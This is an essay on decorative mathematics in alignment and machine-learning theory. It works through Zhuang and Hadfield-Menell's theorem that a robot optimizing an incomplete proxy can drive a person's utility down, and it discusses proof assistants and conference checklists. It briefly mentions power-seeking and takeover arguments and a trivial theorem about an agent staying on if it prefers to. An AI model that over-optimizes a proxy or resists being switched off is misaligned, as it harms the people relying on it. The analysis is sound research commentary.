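The economist Paul Romer named the problem in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). Mathiness looks like mathematical theory, but its words are only loosely connected to its symbols, and the theory is only loosely connected to anything observable. Romer contrasts it with Robert Solow's 1956 model of growth, where the variable "capital" refers to machines and buildings. A 2010 model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott adds an input called "location", which has no unit and refers to nothing observable. They assume without explanation that a country's supply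 of location is proportional to its population, and Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as a 5-year-old.

Another of his examples involves two limits. Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll had a model in which growth settles at a rate $g^*$, but only under an assumption that is hard to justify. They claimed that observers could not tell it apart from a version where the assumption fails at first and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate $\beta$. In that version growth does reach $g^*$ eventually, but the wait gets longer as $\beta$ shrinks. The answer therefore depends on which limit one takes first:

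$$\lim_{\beta \to 0}\,\lim_{T \to \infty} g = g^*, \qquad \lim_{T \to \infty}\,\lim_{\beta \to 0} g = 0$$

People observe growth at a particular date $T$, and if $\beta$ is small enough, the second version hardly grows at that date. Alignment theorems can have the same problem. If an agent has to wait $n$ steps before it starts receiving a reward of 1 per step, its discounted return is $\gamma^n$ times what it would have been without the wait. That factor approaches 1 if $\gamma$ goes to 1 first and 0 if $n$ goes to infinity first. A theorem about very patient agents and very long delays has to specify the order of these limits.

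In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) applied Romer's term to their own field. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers. One result of this pressure is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to a paper without supporting its main claims. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, included a proof that the algorithm converges on convex problems. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. Steinhardt also lists a theorem of his own as spurious.

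They also object to technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings. "Power" in alignment theory may be one such term. Turner and colleagues define it precisely, but a reader who thinks of political power may move from a claim about keeping options open to one about taking over the world, a step that Thorstad criticizes.

Accusations of mathiness are easy to return. Romer preferred Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's treatment of a growth model to Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman's. In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, Brad DeLong replied that Krusell and Smith were the ones guilty of mathiness. A test more specific than the label would help.

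### Removing the mathematics

Deleting the mathematics tests whether it was decorative. It was if readers of the plain argument have at least as much reason to believe the conclusion and know just as well when it applies. Robustness analysis can't test this, because a theorem that restates its premise, such as the one that an agent stays on if it prefers to, holds under every change of assumption.

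Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, have results that come out differently on this check. They study a robot whose proxy omits some of the things a person cares about. One remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted things exactly as they are and give it a proxy that matches the person's utility as long as it does. Their Proposition 2 says that the proxy then equals the person's utility, and the proof substitutes one definition into another. The plain description of the remedy already makes the point. (They use the proposition as a small step and don't present it as a discovery.)

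The informal version of their main theorem, that optimizing an incomplete goal ends badly, is familiar from the story of King Midas. But without the mathematics, a reader would not know that the conclusion needs further conditions, or what they are.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

In the model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The proxy rewards some attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value by any available means.

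Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility must then fall below any given level, under two conditions. The first is that, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Suppose the person's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, resources require $x + y \le 10$, and the proxy rewards only $x$. The best state is $x = y = 5$, with a utility of $2\ln 5 \approx 3.22$. The robot keeps moving resources from $y$ to $x$. At $y = 0.1$ utility is about −0.01, at $y = 0.01$ it is about −2.3, and it falls without limit as $y$ approaches 0. (The theorem assumes a utility for every real value of $x$ and $y$, which the logarithm doesn't supply, so this is an analogue and not an instance.)

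Now suppose $y$ cannot fall below 1. The robot stops at $x = 9$, where utility is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, about 1.02 below the best state. If the world started at $x = y = 2$, where utility is 1.39, the person still gains from the robot's work. The robot does net harm from that starting point only if the floor on $y$ is below about 0.42.

With a utility of $x + y$ and no floor, there is no loss as long as the robot wastes nothing. The states (5, 5), (10, 0) and (1000, −990) are all worth 10. The first condition fails because the robot can trade $y$ for $x$ forever without lowering utility.

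The conditions matter even for the paper's own illustration, a system that recommends content. Its attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say this example meets the theorem's conditions. But the model requires a constraint that tightens whenever an attribute increases, and a sum of squares does so only while the attributes are positive. Utility therefore can't fall without limit. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, the robot ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, so utility is 14.1. That is a loss for a platform that started at 18 but a gain for one that started at 12. The fall in their plot depends on starting with plenty of diversity and well-being.

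A short table can record which assumptions a theorem depends on and how we know it depends on them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not sort their assumptions into kinds, so the sorting in the second column is an interpretation. The first row draws on *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model but includes every attribute people care about in the robot's objective.

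| Assumption | Kind | If relaxed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy omits an attribute | Substantive | Some proxies can still be catastrophic | Conditions derived in later work |
| Extreme changes are impossible or bad (compactness) | Substantive | For some proxy, the robot can maximize it while utility keeps returning to a fixed level | Proved |
| An omitted attribute can fall very low | Substantive | The loss is limited, and there may be a gain | Calculated above for one example |
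| The robot can change omitted attributes | Substantive | If it can't, raising a suitable proxy raises utility | Proved |
| The robot pushes the proxy to its limit | Galilean | Utility can rise before it falls, so stopping early may help | Plotted for one example |
| The proxy never changes | Galilean | With regular updates, a slow robot that wastes nothing improves utility | Proved |
| People know their own utility (used in the remedies) | Galilean | Unknown | Left to future work |
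| Utility, proxy and constraint are continuous | Tractability | Unknown | Not tested |

The remedy in the entry about updating the proxy depends on the robot not wasting resources, which the original theorem did not assume. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tell the person to reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the logarithmic example, at $x = 2$ and $y = 8$, another unit of $x$ is worth about four times as much as another unit of $y$. Rewarding $x$ is therefore right until both reach 5, when the person has to stop the robot or change the proxy. But they prove that if the robot might destroy a lot of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

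### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated hypotheses and from results it has already checked. If a needed hypothesis is missing, a step fails. Lean can also warn when a proof never uses a hypothesis. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume throughout their discussion of remedies that utility is concave, but the proof of Proposition 2 doesn't need this assumption.

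Human reviewers can miss an assumption that contradicts the rest of a paper. Romer describes a 2009 paper by Lucas in which a proof requires $\alpha/\gamma$ to be less than 1. A formula on the same page implies that $\alpha = \gamma + \delta$, where all three numbers are positive, so the ratio is greater than 1. Romer considers this an honest oversight, and a proof assistant would have rejected the step.

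But if Lucas had listed $\alpha/\gamma < 1$ as a hypothesis next to the formula, the proof assistant would have accepted the theorem, because contradictory hypotheses imply any conclusion. Theorists can guard against this by also proving that at least one example satisfies every hypothesis. Even then, a proof assistant doesn't check whether a hypothesis is realistic, and it would also accept the theorem that an agent stays on if it prefers to stay on.

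Nor does a warning about unused hypotheses find every unnecessary one. Skalse and colleagues' proof about proxies really does use shared visit counts, and only a different proof showed that the theorem doesn't need them. (The gap in their theorem on finite policy sets, by contrast, is the kind of error that formalization should catch.)

AI systems that write proofs could make such second proofs much easier to produce. *pAI/MSc* (2026) is about machine-learning theory done by AI under human supervision, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) evaluates AI-written proofs on qualities other than correctness. A theorist could ask an AI system to rederive a result without assuming continuity, for example, and have Lean check the proof. People would still have to choose which changes are informative and check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

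When proofs take little effort, it is also easier to report only the successes. If an AI system tries 20 independent replacements of an assumption, even an artefact with a 0.3 chance of surviving each one will almost certainly survive at least one. A theorist who reports a success therefore has to report the failures too.

Decorative mathematics would also become easier to write. Romer compares mathiness to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognize a bad car stop paying for good ones. Readers who have wasted time on empty proofs stop checking any, and authors then have little reason to do careful work. He was writing about economists who wrote their own proofs, and the argument is stronger when a proof takes minutes to produce.

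### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, already asks for something close to robustness analysis. Under its 2026 checklist, authors should point out strong assumptions "and how robust the results are to violations of these assumptions". Its examples include independence, noiseless settings and well-specified models. Authors should also consider how the assumptions might fail in practice and what would follow. Under a separate item, they should give the full set of assumptions and a complete proof for every theoretical result. NeurIPS has asked about robustness since it introduced the checklist in 2021.

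The checklist has no question about which conclusion needs which assumption, or about whether a claim of robustness comes from a proof, a simulation or a guess. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for theory papers, reviewers should weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. This protects new ideas from unreasonable demands, but an assumption that a whole field shares may never be challenged. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to conferences on language processing, requires a section on limitations.

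Evidence on compliance is indirect. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, had GPT-4 review the checklists of 234 submissions from volunteers before the NeurIPS deadline. Authors had answered "yes" to most questions, yet GPT-4 recommended improvements on between 8 and 13 of the 15 items in every submission. These recommendations are a poor measure of compliance because GPT-4 also made mistakes. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccuracy, 14 reported excessive strictness, and two said GPT-4 was bad at mathematical papers. Goldberg and colleagues also made GPT-4 more lenient by having an AI rewrite the authors' justifications.

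Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 checklist answers from a 2025 language-processing conference. They judged 44.9 percent of the justifications for answering "no" to be poor or in bad faith, often because the justifications were very short or empty. About 6 percent of checklists contained contradictory answers. This suggests that many authors fill in such forms carelessly, but the checklist has no question about the assumptions of theorems. Neither study examined whether theorists had tested the assumptions they disclosed.

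*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a self-reported checklist verifies only what authors intend, since someone who fabricated results could answer "yes" to every question. This objection is weaker for theorems, because a reader can check a published proof without trusting its author, but the reader would still have to trust a claim of robustness that comes without proof.

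### Costs and objections

Authors worry about space, since a NeurIPS (2026) paper can have only nine pages of content. Five authors surveyed by Goldberg and colleagues said that page limits stopped them from acting on useful feedback. Appendices don't count towards the limit, so details naturally go there. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), for example, the main text simplifies the theorems and one part of the appendix collects all the assumptions. This meets the checklist's requirements and helps a careful reader, but anyone who quotes the simplified version may leave out a condition that matters. A table like the one above could fit in the main text.

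Authors may also fear that reviewers will use their honesty against them. The NeurIPS checklist acknowledges this fear and says reviewers will be told not to penalize honesty. But Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may merit more "yes" answers, but an author could reasonably conclude that answering "no" hurts a paper's chances.

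The remaining drawback is the time it takes. *REAL ML* (2022), a set of worksheets for describing a paper's limitations, allows about 25 minutes for drafting the limitations section once the author has filled in the worksheet. Proving a theorem again without one of its assumptions can take months, so it would be unreasonable to require this for every assumption before publication. But writing "not tested" beside an assumption takes a few seconds and shows other researchers where to start.
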